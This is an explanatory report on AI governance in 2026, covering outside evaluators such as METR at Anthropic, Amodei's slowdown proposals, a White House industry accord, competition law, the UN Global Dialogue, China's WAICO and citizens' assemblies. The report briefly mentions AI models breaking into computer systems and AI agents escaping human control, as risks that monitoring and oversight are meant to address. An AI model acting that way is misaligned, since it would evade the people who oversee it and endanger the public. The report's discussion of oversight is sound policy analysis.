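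### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic carried out its pledge on embedded evaluators within about five weeks. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that on 15 October the company announced it had given six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic staff may talk to them much as they would to a colleague working on the same risks, except about customer data, legally privileged material and details of how the models are built.

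METR is the only organisation in the highest of three tiers of outside evaluator, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Groups in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without permission. METR can also publish without permission, but Anthropic may remove information in a few categories fixed in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified.

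OpenAI's progress is less clear. In mid-October, UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* still described OpenAI's plan as a promise. After Amodei's second essay, Mowshowitz wrote that "the labs" were giving evaluators access, but less than employees get, partly to protect intellectual property.

Six people are also very few for a company of Anthropic's size. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, and that six researchers would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. He still thinks the arrangement is better than nothing. It would help a slowdown mainly because rivals could eventually learn from someone other than Anthropic whether the company was keeping its word. But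 the researchers' job is to check and report, so the company still decides whether to slow down.

METR's separate November study, which began before the pledge, shows why publication is difficult. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, admitted the company "redacted a lot" and made METR's work harder to check. He said the missing details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. His concern is reasonable, but politicians and rivals need some of those details to judge how urgent a slowdown is.

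### If rivals don't slow down

A company that slows down alone may lose its place to a less careful one. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by racing whatever the others do, although all of them might prefer that everyone slowed down. Outside evaluators would help because each company could see that the others were complying. But evaluators would have to work at every frontier company, and each company would need to trust the evaluators at its rivals.

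China is a harder problem. Amodei wants the United States to restrict China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, protect American models from theft and stop unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one. He thinks these measures would let American companies slow down without losing their lead.

According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of his proposals, he writes in the second essay that American frontier companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A delay of "an extra year or two" would use up that lead if Chinese developers kept their present pace. The plan therefore works only if export controls and better security slow China by a similar amount, or if China agrees to slow down too. Distillation would limit the loss, because developers who learn from American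 models will have less to copy if those models improve more slowly.

The chip controls may also make an agreement less likely. Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's first essay an attempt to curb China's AI development and keep China out of global governance. Amodei wants to both restrain China and cooperate with it. Rivals have done both before, but Chinese negotiators have reason to ask what they would get for slowing down if the controls stayed.

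### Competition law and the interests of leading companies

Competition law in the United States and the EU restricts agreements between rivals to limit output or hold products back, because such agreements usually leave customers with higher prices or worse products. A deal in which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI promised to train their next models more slowly could look much like such an agreement, whatever its purpose. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told AI companies to police themselves without a "cartel", according to Freedom Bunker.

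Legislation would remove much of this difficulty, since companies that obey the same law have not made a deal with each other. Competition law also does not stop a company from independently deciding to admit evaluators or delay its model. Common safety standards are a less clear case. Companies in many industries write technical standards together, but a standard for how quickly models may improve would limit competition over product quality.

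Critics also suspect that the leading companies want rules in order to keep competitors out. According to Freedom Bunker, the start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam argues that large companies can afford many lawyers and would end up writing the rules themselves. He adds that Amodei talks at length about controlling AI but never about controlling the officials who could shut it down. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could use badly designed powers to slow every company except its favourite.

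Amodei replied to similar criticism in August that the effect of regulation depends on its content, and that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow down frontier companies, Fortune (2026) reports. The law he outlined in November fits that description fairly well. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains that it would apply only to frontier companies, let American states pass stricter rules and leave companies liable for the harm they cause. A company that wanted the law to protect it would be unlikely to ask for the last two. The rules could still make it harder for a smaller company to join the frontier, though. Anthropic's shares also rose about 8% in early trading on the day the second essay appeared, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, which suggests that investors did not see the plan as a serious threat to profits.

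Self-interest can't explain all the support for slowing down. Hinton and Bengio work at universities, and employees who sign letters supporting a slowdown may own shares that would lose value if their company fell behind. But self-interest is a good reason to leave decisions about the pace of development to a public body, with safeguards against favouritism.

### What legislatures would do with the time

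Extra time helps democratic institutions only if they use it. Governments took about half a century to act on the early warnings about leaded petrol. In 2026, the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI, giving itself more time for standards that were already late. A slowdown could also remove the urgency that makes politicians act.

One reply is that safety researchers would use the time even if legislators did not. This is true of Amodei's first plan, but even with safer models, a company would still decide by itself which risks the public should bear. A better reply is to tie the slowdown to results. Under Amodei's November proposal, a public agency would set capability thresholds, and companies could not train or deploy models beyond them without matching improvements in safety. A company would then have to wait until the safety work was done, rather than until a deadline passed. Amodei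 suggests no values for the thresholds, so the agency would have to choose them, which is the hardest part of the law.

The proposal would also limit how fast companies can use AI to improve AI. After finishing a much more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next frontier model, except for safety work. The agency could extend the wait. Regulators could also block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.

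All of this requires Congress to act first. Slow legislatures make a slowdown attractive, but they would also have to impose it unless companies slowed down voluntarily. In his September essay, Amodei proposed that companies work on common standards while the law catches up. By the end of November, he argued that self-regulation is not enough because a single company that ignored the rules could endanger the public. The incoming Congress has a Democratic majority, which may improve the chances of a law, but Trump could veto it, as Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* notes.

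In the meantime, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period for its own models and delayed training its next one by at least six weeks. Amodei describes these measures as experiments and has not promised to keep them.

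## The view that international rules would do more harm than good

Amodei's plan needs Congress to pass a law and, later, other governments to sign agreements. Opponents of international rules, the most powerful of whom are in the Trump administration, think the agreements would be a mistake, and many don't want the law either. They argue that mistakes in early rules would be hard to undo, that a country which restrains itself loses its lead to a rival, and that no country's voters could remove a global regulator.

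Vice President JD Vance set out the position at the AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not "AI safety". Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) lists his four priorities: keeping American AI the world's gold standard, avoiding excessive regulation, removing ideological bias from AI, and making sure workers benefit. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said, according to The Washington Times (2025). He thought it would be won by building, for example, power plants and chip factories. More than 60 countries signed a joint statement at the summit, but the United States did not.

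President Trump was blunter at a meeting of APEC, a consultative forum of 21 Pacific economies, in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. He called AI "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. He then said, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", according to News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026).

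### The case against global rules

In *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, welcomed Vance's speech as a rejection of the precautionary principle. Under that principle, governments restrict a technology that might do serious harm before the harm is proven. R Street prefers "permissionless innovation", in which developers can try things without asking first and the law deals with harms as they appear.

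The Collingridge dilemma gives this argument some support, because lawmakers who act early don't yet know a technology's effects. The training threshold and the postponed high-risk duties in the EU's AI Act illustrate this problem. An international rule would be harder to fix, since many governments have to agree on the change. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic required every moving vehicle to have a driver. An amendment that allowed automated driving, provided the driver could override it, took effect only in 2016.

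Trump relies most on the argument about rivals. In a CBS interview broadcast on 8 November 2026, he warned that regulation could drop America into "a deep second position" behind China. He added that "if we don't have it, China's going to have it", according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. Laffin (2026), in *America couldn't govern AI if it wanted to*, reaches a similar conclusion with much less optimism. He argues that regulating AI would require a shared morality that Americans no longer have, so the realistic course is to beat China and pray that any catastrophes are small.

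The third argument, suggested by the word "globalist," is that Americans can vote against politicians who pass an AI law they dislike but could not vote out the head of a world AI agency. This worry has some basis. Newsmax's *China's Xi Uses APEC to Challenge US on AI, Trade* (2025) reports that when Xi Jinping promoted the World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, he said it could set governance rules. An authoritarian government had proposed that body and planned to host it in Shanghai, and American voters would have no say over it.

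Still, no international body can regulate American companies without American consent. Two-thirds of the Senate would have to approve a treaty, and the government could insist on a right to withdraw. Voters would lose more control after ratification, if officials began to interpret the treaty in ways nobody had voted on. Members of the European Parliament made a similar complaint about the EU's Code of Practice.

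### Global rules, domestic law and talks with China

A politician who opposes global regulation of AI can still want a national law, and one who opposes both can still negotiate with China. Trump's record differs on each of these three issues.

| Issue | What Trump has said | What he or his administration has done |
|---|---|---|
| Global regulation | Opposes it in "any form" | Stayed out of the Paris statement |
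| Domestic law | Rejected it in September 2026, said he didn't mind "guardrails" in November | Challenged state laws and chose a voluntary accord |
| Talks with China | Called for cooperation, according to Beijing | Agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents |

Trump and Xi agreed on the incident channel in September. On the day of the APEC speech, Xi asked for closer coordination to keep AI under human control. China's foreign ministry says Trump also called for cooperation on "super intelligence", but its account includes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

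*'Deregulatory flavor'* (Stancy, 2025) reports that Vance had warned in Paris against coordinating with "hostile foreign adversaries" on AI capabilities. Warning each other about accidents is much narrower than developing AI together, so the administration can exchange such warnings without contradicting Vance. It also cooperates with friendlier countries. Four days before the APEC speech, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technology and supply chains, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*.

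Trump's position on domestic law is less clear. In December 2025, he signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and his adviser David Sacks to prepare a single federal law to replace them. In September 2026, he said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong, smart president (Scribner, 2026, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*). But in the November interview, he said "I don't mind guardrails" and that he would "absolutely" work with Democrats on AI safety.

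The interview and the APEC speech, 11 days apart, are consistent if "guardrails" means rules that Americans write for themselves. But Trump did not name a rule he would accept, and The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed* notes that it is unclear how far his openness goes. Lautier, in *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA*, concludes that Trump accepts only guardrails that have not yet been written.

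### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The administration's alternative to regulation is a one-page voluntary commitment. Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the text, in which each company promises four layers of control:

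1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. This covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems.
2. **An internal team.** Its staff check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** It makes its own assessment of the controls.
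4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the internal team and the auditor, and make sure the company acts on them.

The companies also promise to meet to establish standards and best practices. According to the text, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who doubts that the whole industry needs to slow down, called the Accord "a significant positive step". It suits his position because each company takes responsibility for its own models and none has to agree with its rivals on a slower pace.

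The main overseer is a board committee within the company. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord establishes no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Two companies could therefore pass their audits after very different tests.

Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal policy. According to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026), Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The Force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), so its report is due around the start of February 2027.

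Members of the administration's AI task force met the companies on 3 December to discuss how to carry out the Accord. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they set these dates:

- By 31 December 2026, each company forms its internal team, hires an outside auditor and announces how it will put its internal controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, it has minimum standards for those controls. It "will aim" to have its board committee meet by the same day to review compliance.

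Two months after the signing, the main joint result was a timetable. That is still fast compared with regulation. The EU spent years on the AI Act, and its experts then took a little over nine months to draft the Code of Practice. If the companies meet their deadlines, all six will have outside auditors about three months after they promised to hire them.

### Does competition with China support the case?

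By Amodei's estimate, a year's delay could erase the lead that Trump wants to protect. This is an argument against one country slowing down alone, but an agreement that slowed both countries equally would preserve the American lead. To oppose such an agreement, Trump would have to argue that China would cheat or that the United States could not detect cheating, so the central question is verification.

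His claim that "China has no guardrails" is wrong as stated. Ross Douthat, who interviewed him for CBS, objected that Beijing has the guardrails of a totalitarian state. Since 2023, Chinese companies have needed a security assessment before offering the public generative AI services that could influence opinion. But these controls deal largely with political content, so the claim is closer to the truth for the dangers that worry Amodei, such as AI agents that escape human control.

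There is also little sign so far that European-style safety rules make companies lose their lead. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all signed the EU's Code and remained ahead of their Chinese rivals. This is weak evidence, because enforcement has barely begun and any harm to the companies may come later. But Vance himself said in Paris that power plants and chip factories would decide the outcome, and requiring companies to test models before release would not stop anyone from building them.

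Trump also assumes that whoever builds the best AI first will win overall. Sebastian Mallaby, an economics writer, doubts this in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the “Singularity Delusion”* (2026). He thinks the race may depend less on who builds the smartest model first than on which country puts AI to work across its economy. If he is right, a few months' delay at the frontier would matter less than Trump fears, and rules that make it hard for hospitals, banks and factories to use AI would matter more. The competition argument would then be stronger against the EU's duties for high-risk uses than against safety tests for a few frontier companies.

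### Self-policing without a penalty

A company that breaks the Accord faces no fine or court order under it. The promised audit reports go to its own board, so the public might never learn of a failure. American law against deceptive business practices could punish a company for lying to customers about its audits, but not for the missing safeguard.

The four layers closely resemble how large American companies check their accounts, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside auditor and an audit committee of the board. In finance, though, the law requires the audit. Even so, the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after its outside auditor had approved misleading accounts. Congress then created a public body to inspect auditors and made executives liable to prison for knowingly certifying false accounts. The Accord copies the structure but leaves out the legal duties and the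 inspections.

Self-policing can still do some good, because a company's directors may worry about lawsuits, customers and their own reputations, and a bad audit report makes it harder for them to claim they knew nothing. Anthropic let in METR's researchers though no law required it. But a company is most likely to drop a voluntary safeguard when it is expensive or when a rival is catching up, which is also when the public most needs it. The Biden White House had already obtained voluntary safety commitments in 2023, and the new Accord adds no penalty.

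Trump does see a role for punishment. He told Douthat that the Justice Department could manage the risk, and said he had advised the head of one large AI company, whom he did not name, to get ready for prison. Prosecution after the fact fits permissionless innovation and can deter ordinary recklessness. But it is much less useful against an irreversible disaster, and it is possible only if the company has broken a law.

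Informal arrangements between the White House and the industry have another drawback. In August, the administration met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to settle how it would handle frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration kept the resulting rulebook private and that smaller AI companies were unhappy about it. Opponents of regulation often warn that large firms will shape the rules to suit themselves, but large firms can also do that in a private meeting, where outsiders are less likely to notice.

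### What the midterm elections changed

The argument about electorates is also a problem for supporters of self-policing, because voters did not choose the companies' directors or auditors. American voters also seem dissatisfied with the present arrangement. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in late September 2026, 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of it (International Business Times UK, *Bill O'Reilly Says Trump Is 'Not Scared' of AI*, 2026). The poll was taken before the Accord and does not show which rules respondents would support.

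On 3 November, the Republicans lost both the House and the Senate. Enikos' *Τραμπ στο CBS* puts their losses at more than 40 House seats and at least seven in the Senate. AI was probably not the main reason. Trump blamed the war with Iran, rising fuel prices and his absence from the ballot.

The result has not changed any AI law yet, because the new Congress does not meet until January 2027. The Democrats will then control the committees, so they can summon company leaders, demand documents and decide which AI bills reach a vote. They can also block a federal law that only overrides the states' rules. Passing their own law will be harder, because most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers.

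Much therefore depends on whether Trump meant what he said about guardrails. Bill O'Reilly, a conservative commentator, said in December that he would be surprised if Trump vetoed a law regulating AI, but Trump himself has not ruled out a veto.

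## The view that smaller states and the public must have a say

People who want more countries and citizens involved in decisions about AI think speed is the wrong test, because a small group can decide quickly and still have no right to decide for everyone else. Supporters of adaptable laws, slower development and self-policing instead disagree about how fast AI and governments should move. The White House Accord is fast compared with regulation, but most people in the world never had a chance to vote for or against the one president and six company leaders who signed it. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, said in July 2026 that AI is too consequential to be shaped by a few, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026).

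Computing power is just as concentrated. Tanner and colleagues report the UN scientific panel's finding that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%, with all other countries sharing the remaining tenth. Countries that rely on American models also depend on decisions made in Washington. In 2026, the US government delayed the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Tanner and colleagues summarise a discussion in which experts said the delay had led many members of Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing chip and AI supply chains, to seek reassurance that they would keep access to leading American models.

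Widening participation can mean including more governments in the talks or giving ordinary citizens more influence. The first doesn't always lead to the second, since a president can win a seat in the talks without consulting the public.

### How many countries take part in AI initiatives

*Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 report by the UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts, examined seven prominent initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD's AI principles, the Bletchley Declaration and the drafting of the Council of Europe's AI treaty. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the United States took part in all seven, though only G7 members could have done so, because one of the initiatives was a G7 statement. More significantly, 118 countries, mostly in the Global South and making up about three-fifths of the UN's membership, took part in none.

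Participation has since widened. Pax Silica had 24 signatories by the summer of 2026, China's World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) had 38 by November, and the UN now has a forum open to all 193 members. The UN justified the forum in a press release, carried by IT-Online as *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026), which argued that countries with advanced AI sectors have written most of the rules and that the countries most exposed to AI's consequences have had the least say.

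### The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance

The General Assembly established the Global Dialogue by consensus, according to *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on *EJIL: Talk!*, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*. The Dialogue's mandate is to let governments and other groups discuss AI governance together, and it has no power to make rules. The UN ambassadors of two small countries, El Salvador and Estonia, chaired the first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. After six months of consultations, delegates held plenary sessions on AI's opportunities and effects, unequal access to AI, safety, and human rights and oversight.

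Companies, universities and civil society groups could take part if they registered. According to eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, people acting only in a personal capacity could not attend, though anyone could watch online.

CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports that the co-chairs counted delegations from 163 countries, more than 60 ministers and over 3,000 participants. Other counts of participants range from 2,200 to 4,200. By the co-chairs' figures, about 30 UN members were missing. Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian co-chair, acknowledged criticism that the organisers could not accommodate every member state, according to an event report by the Global Network Initiative. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about economic growth and AI adoption.

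The session's main product was the co-chairs' summary, which commits no government to anything. It includes calls for more investment in computing power, data and skills, so that developing countries can help to build and govern AI as well as use it. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, also asked for financing and for progress that others could measure (South Centre, 2026). A UN fund for AI was under discussion, but Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, said it was too early to talk about figures.

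The Dialogue has a mandate to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027. More than 500 of the written submissions asked for the process to continue beyond July, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). Several of the experts whom Tanner and colleagues summarise thought the meeting gave governments of the Global South their first real opportunity to influence global AI governance, while others found the discussion abstract.

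### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

Unlike the Dialogue, WAICO is set up by a treaty, and countries have to join it. It aims to promote international cooperation on AI and to keep AI's development "beneficial, safe and fair", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* reports that the first 29 signatories included Russia, Belarus, Cuba, Venezuela and Brazil, and that 10 were from Africa and 12 from Asia. Indonesia and South Africa were also among them. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

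In November, China became the first of 38 founding members to approve the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). Members held their first summit in Beijing the same month. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports that Iran demanded affordable access to computing power and AI models for all countries at the summit and criticised technological restrictions. China has also invited the United States to join.

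The attraction for a poorer country is practical. China's companies release many of their models openly, and its diplomats promise help with building AI at home. WAICO's benefits are less certain. Some of the experts in Tanner and colleagues' summary thought the launch was mainly for show and lacked clear commitments. When China's foreign ministry announced the signing, it described the organisation's aims and its Shanghai headquarters but not how members would vote or who would pay. Those rules matter to small members because an organisation that depends on its host for money can easily follow the host's priorities.

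Chinese institutions have also proposed a stronger role for the UN. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) proposes a platform, mandated by the General Assembly, to coordinate the UN's scattered work on AI, set standards and have some power to oversee them. Conventions would gradually add duties for states. Experts would discuss manageable risks, specialised organisations would handle those in their own fields, and ministers or heads of government would deal with the most serious. The proposal draws on existing systems such as the Convention on Nuclear Safety, under which governments review one another's safety reports, and the international rules for reporting disease outbreaks.

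The World Internet Conference is a Beijing-based organisation with close ties to the Chinese government. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. Contributors came from Chinese companies such as Alibaba Cloud and Tencent, and from universities in Britain, Germany and Brazil, but everyone in the writing group came from a Chinese institution or the Conference. The text criticises export controls and rules made by "small cliques", which is also China's complaint about American policy. China's interest in the proposal doesn't make it wrong, but a government that wanted chips more than outside scrutiny could support all of it now and resist the oversight powers later.

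### Slow forums and undemocratic governments

UN officials concede that universal agreement is slow. Baerbock calls agreement among 193 states "almost impossible" in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm* (Donmez, 2026) reports her proposal that willing countries start without the rest, as groups of countries have done on climate change and human rights. This would save time, but the countries best able to go first are usually those with money and expertise, so the others would again receive rules they had not helped to write.

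A better defence of universal talks is that excluding states can cause delays later. Governments that had no part in writing a rule have less reason to enforce it, and developers could move their data centres to those countries. How much this matters depends on the risk. The United States and China together have about 90% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, so an agreement between the two could slow the most advanced training without the other 191 states. But it would not give those states a say in how AI affects their workers and children. Those states would also matter more to safety if developers learned to build dangerous models with much less computing power.

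Many governments at the UN do not answer to their own voters, so giving a state such as Belarus a vote does not give its people a say. Governments at the Dialogue also disagreed about human rights. EJIL: Talk! found no reference to them in the statement of the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance grounded in human rights law. Japan's statement did not mention human rights either, so the omission is not a reliable sign of an authoritarian government.

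Defenders can reply that keeping dictatorships out of the talks also keeps out many democracies. Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa all signed the WAICO agreement, and none belongs to the G7. If Western governments offer them no real part in writing the rules, such countries have more reason to turn to Shanghai. They don't always have to choose, though. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and signed the WAICO agreement in July, so a smaller state can use the rivalry between Washington and Beijing to gain from both.

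The AI for Good Global Commission shows how a body can include small states and still leave out citizens. The UN's telecommunications agency launched it in July 2026 with about 44 members. The leaders of Rwanda, Namibia, Togo and other small countries sit on it beside executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft. But Stokel-Walker reports that it has no members from civil society or academia. Critics argued in an open letter that governments and companies should not shape AI governance alone.

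### Consent before companies build far more capable AI

Lazar and Pascal (2024) argue in *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?* that citizens should decide whether companies may build artificial general intelligence (AGI) at all. They define AGI as a system that can do any cognitive task at least as well as the median person. Seth Lazar is a philosopher, and Alex Pascal worked on AI policy in the Biden White House.

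Their argument starts from the principle that the people are sovereign in a democracy. AGI would change everyone's life, and societies can choose whether to build it, as they have held back other technologies such as human cloning. At present, a few people at a few companies are making that choice. Safety rules do not solve this problem, because they only govern how companies build AGI, without settling whether the public wants it. Lazar and Pascal add that even safe AGI could end democracy. If it governed better than people do, they would be tempted to let it make more and more decisions and eventually choose society's priorities.

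Democracies have seldom asked the public's permission before a new technology is introduced, and voters can elect a government that bans it. But a ban may come too late for a technology that spreads quickly, and nobody can opt out of an economy that AGI has transformed. The harder question is what would count as consent. Lazar and Pascal do not set out a procedure for obtaining it. An American referendum would include only Americans, and no institution could hold a global one. If each country had a veto, a single government could block AGI for everyone, but it could not enforce that decision on the United States or China.

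Opinion polls show unease about AI rather than rejection of it. In 2025, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed more than 28,000 adults in 25 countries for *How People Around the World View AI*. Across those countries, a median of 34% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 16% were more excited than concerned, and 42% were equally concerned and excited. A median of 53% trusted the EU to regulate the use of AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China.

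These answers suggest that many people would not want Washington or Beijing to regulate AI on their behalf. They do not show that the public would accept a delay in useful products or reject AGI, because the questions were about AI in daily life and AI regulation. Pew also ran the survey before the AI agent incidents of 2026.

### How a citizens' assembly works

A citizens' assembly goes further than a poll because its members learn about a question before they answer it. Ovadya (2023), in *Reimagining Democracy for AI*, describes the usual method:

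1. The organisers choose between 40 and 800 people by lottery, so that the group resembles the population.
2. They pay the members for their time, often 40 hours or more, and may provide childcare so that more people can accept.
3. Members read briefings and question experts and people with a stake in the outcome.
4. They discuss the options with trained facilitators and agree on recommendations.

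Governments have held hundreds of these assemblies. Ireland's is the best known of those that led to a change in the law. In 2017, its 99 randomly chosen citizens recommended that the country relax its ban on abortion. The assembly had no power to change the constitution, so its proposal went to politicians and then to a referendum, where voters approved the change the following year.

AI companies have tried shorter versions. In 2023, Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans, chosen to roughly represent the public, to propose and vote on principles for an AI system to follow. Anthropic's staff removed duplicates, changed some of the wording and trained a research model on the result. The company later used one of the principles, which encourages respect for the rights of people with disabilities, in training a model that it released. Participants voted online and did not spend days with experts,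 so this was closer to a consultation than to a full assembly. Anthropic also chose the subject, and it asked participants how a model should behave but not whether the company should build a more powerful one.

Deliberation can also cross borders. Meta, the owner of Facebook, held a deliberation across 32 countries in 19 languages on policies involving trade-offs between privacy and security. Aviv Ovadya, who promotes such processes and has advised OpenAI on a similar programme, calls it far from perfect but a valuable first test.

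### The Democracy Levels framework

Companies can easily describe any consultation as democratic. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) offers a scale for checking how much power a company or government has actually given up. Its running example is a set of rules on how AI systems may persuade people.

| Level | Power of the democratic process | What happens to the persuasion rules |
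|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The company or government writes them alone |
| 1 | Informs the decision | Citizens make recommendations, and the authority interprets them |
| 2 | Specifies the decision | Citizens write the rules, which apply unless the authority changes or vetoes them by a procedure set in advance |
| 3 | Binds the authority | The rules apply as written unless a set procedure finds them infeasible |
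| 4 | Starts automatically | A binding process begins whenever an agreed condition is met, such as a planned model release |
| 5 | Governs the process itself | Democratic bodies also decide when and how citizens review the rules |

Ovadya and colleagues put Anthropic's experiment and Meta's public forums on AI at level 1. They say Anthropic could have reached level 2 by setting in advance how it would edit, accept or reject the public's principles, and level 3 by promising to adopt them.

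A high level doesn't guarantee a good process. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions on individual posts, which puts it at level 4, but its members do not represent the public. Ovadya and colleagues therefore also assess whether participants are representative and well informed, whether the authority can bind itself, and whether the public trusts the process. They warn against giving binding power to a process that fails on these points. Two of them worked at Meta, though the group rates Meta's AI forums no higher than anyone else's.

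### Can assemblies bind anyone?

Lazar and Pascal write that "democratic inputs are not the same as democratic control". Investors who have put tens of billions of dollars into a company expect to influence its decisions, and a company at level 1 can ignore any recommendation that would cost too much. A company's promise to obey an assembly would usually be voluntary, and the company could later withdraw it.

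Ovadya and colleagues accept that government action is crucial but reply that companies can set up these processes faster than parliaments can pass laws. Governments could then copy what works. This is plausible for questions about a model's tone or its treatment of private information. But a company has the most to lose from giving citizens a binding vote on whether to build the next model at all, so it is unlikely to be the first to offer one.

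Critics also worry that assemblies would slow AI down and help undemocratic rivals. Much of the delay comes from setting up each assembly from scratch, so Ovadya suggests holding one every month or quarter and choosing the exact question shortly before it meets. He also thinks AI could help with translation and finding points of agreement. An assembly that met every quarter would keep up with AI better than most legislatures do. Its members would still need reliable evidence about the newest models, and AI companies hold most of it.

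A global assembly would have to include people who live under authoritarian governments. Ovadya notes that parts of China have held similar deliberations and that Chinese citizens took part in a pilot assembly on climate change. He thinks Beijing might accept an assembly on AI if the government could control how the proceedings were broadcast in China. Chinese citizens could then contribute ideas, but other participants could not be sure they were speaking freely, and the Chinese government would not be obliged to act on the result.

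Assemblies have better prospects inside democracies, where a law can give them a defined role. The agency in Amodei's proposed law, for example, would have to decide how much risk is acceptable before a company trains a more capable model. Experts can estimate the risk, but how much to accept is a question of values. Congress could require the agency to put that question to an assembly, adopt the answer by default and give public reasons for any veto. This would be a level 2 process, and elected politicians could still change the law if they disliked the results.

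## How long laws and treaties take compared with AI progress

All four views depend partly on how fast governments can act, and the dates of existing laws give some idea of that. The EU's AI Act took 1,198 days from the European Commission's proposal to its entry into force, and another two years passed before anyone could enforce its rules on general-purpose models. California passed a much narrower law in under nine months. The Council of Europe's AI treaty opened for signature in September 2024 but still isn't binding on anyone.

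### Dates of the main AI laws

| Law | Proposed | Adopted or signed | Entry into force and enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 21 April 2021 | 13 June 2024 | In force 1 August 2024; enforcement powers over general-purpose models from 2 August 2026; first formal requests later that month |
| EU Omnibus amendment | 19 November 2025 | 8 July 2026 | In force 27 July 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 7 January 2025 | 29 September 2025 | In force, with civil penalties, from 1 January 2026 |
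| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | In force from 1 January 2027 |
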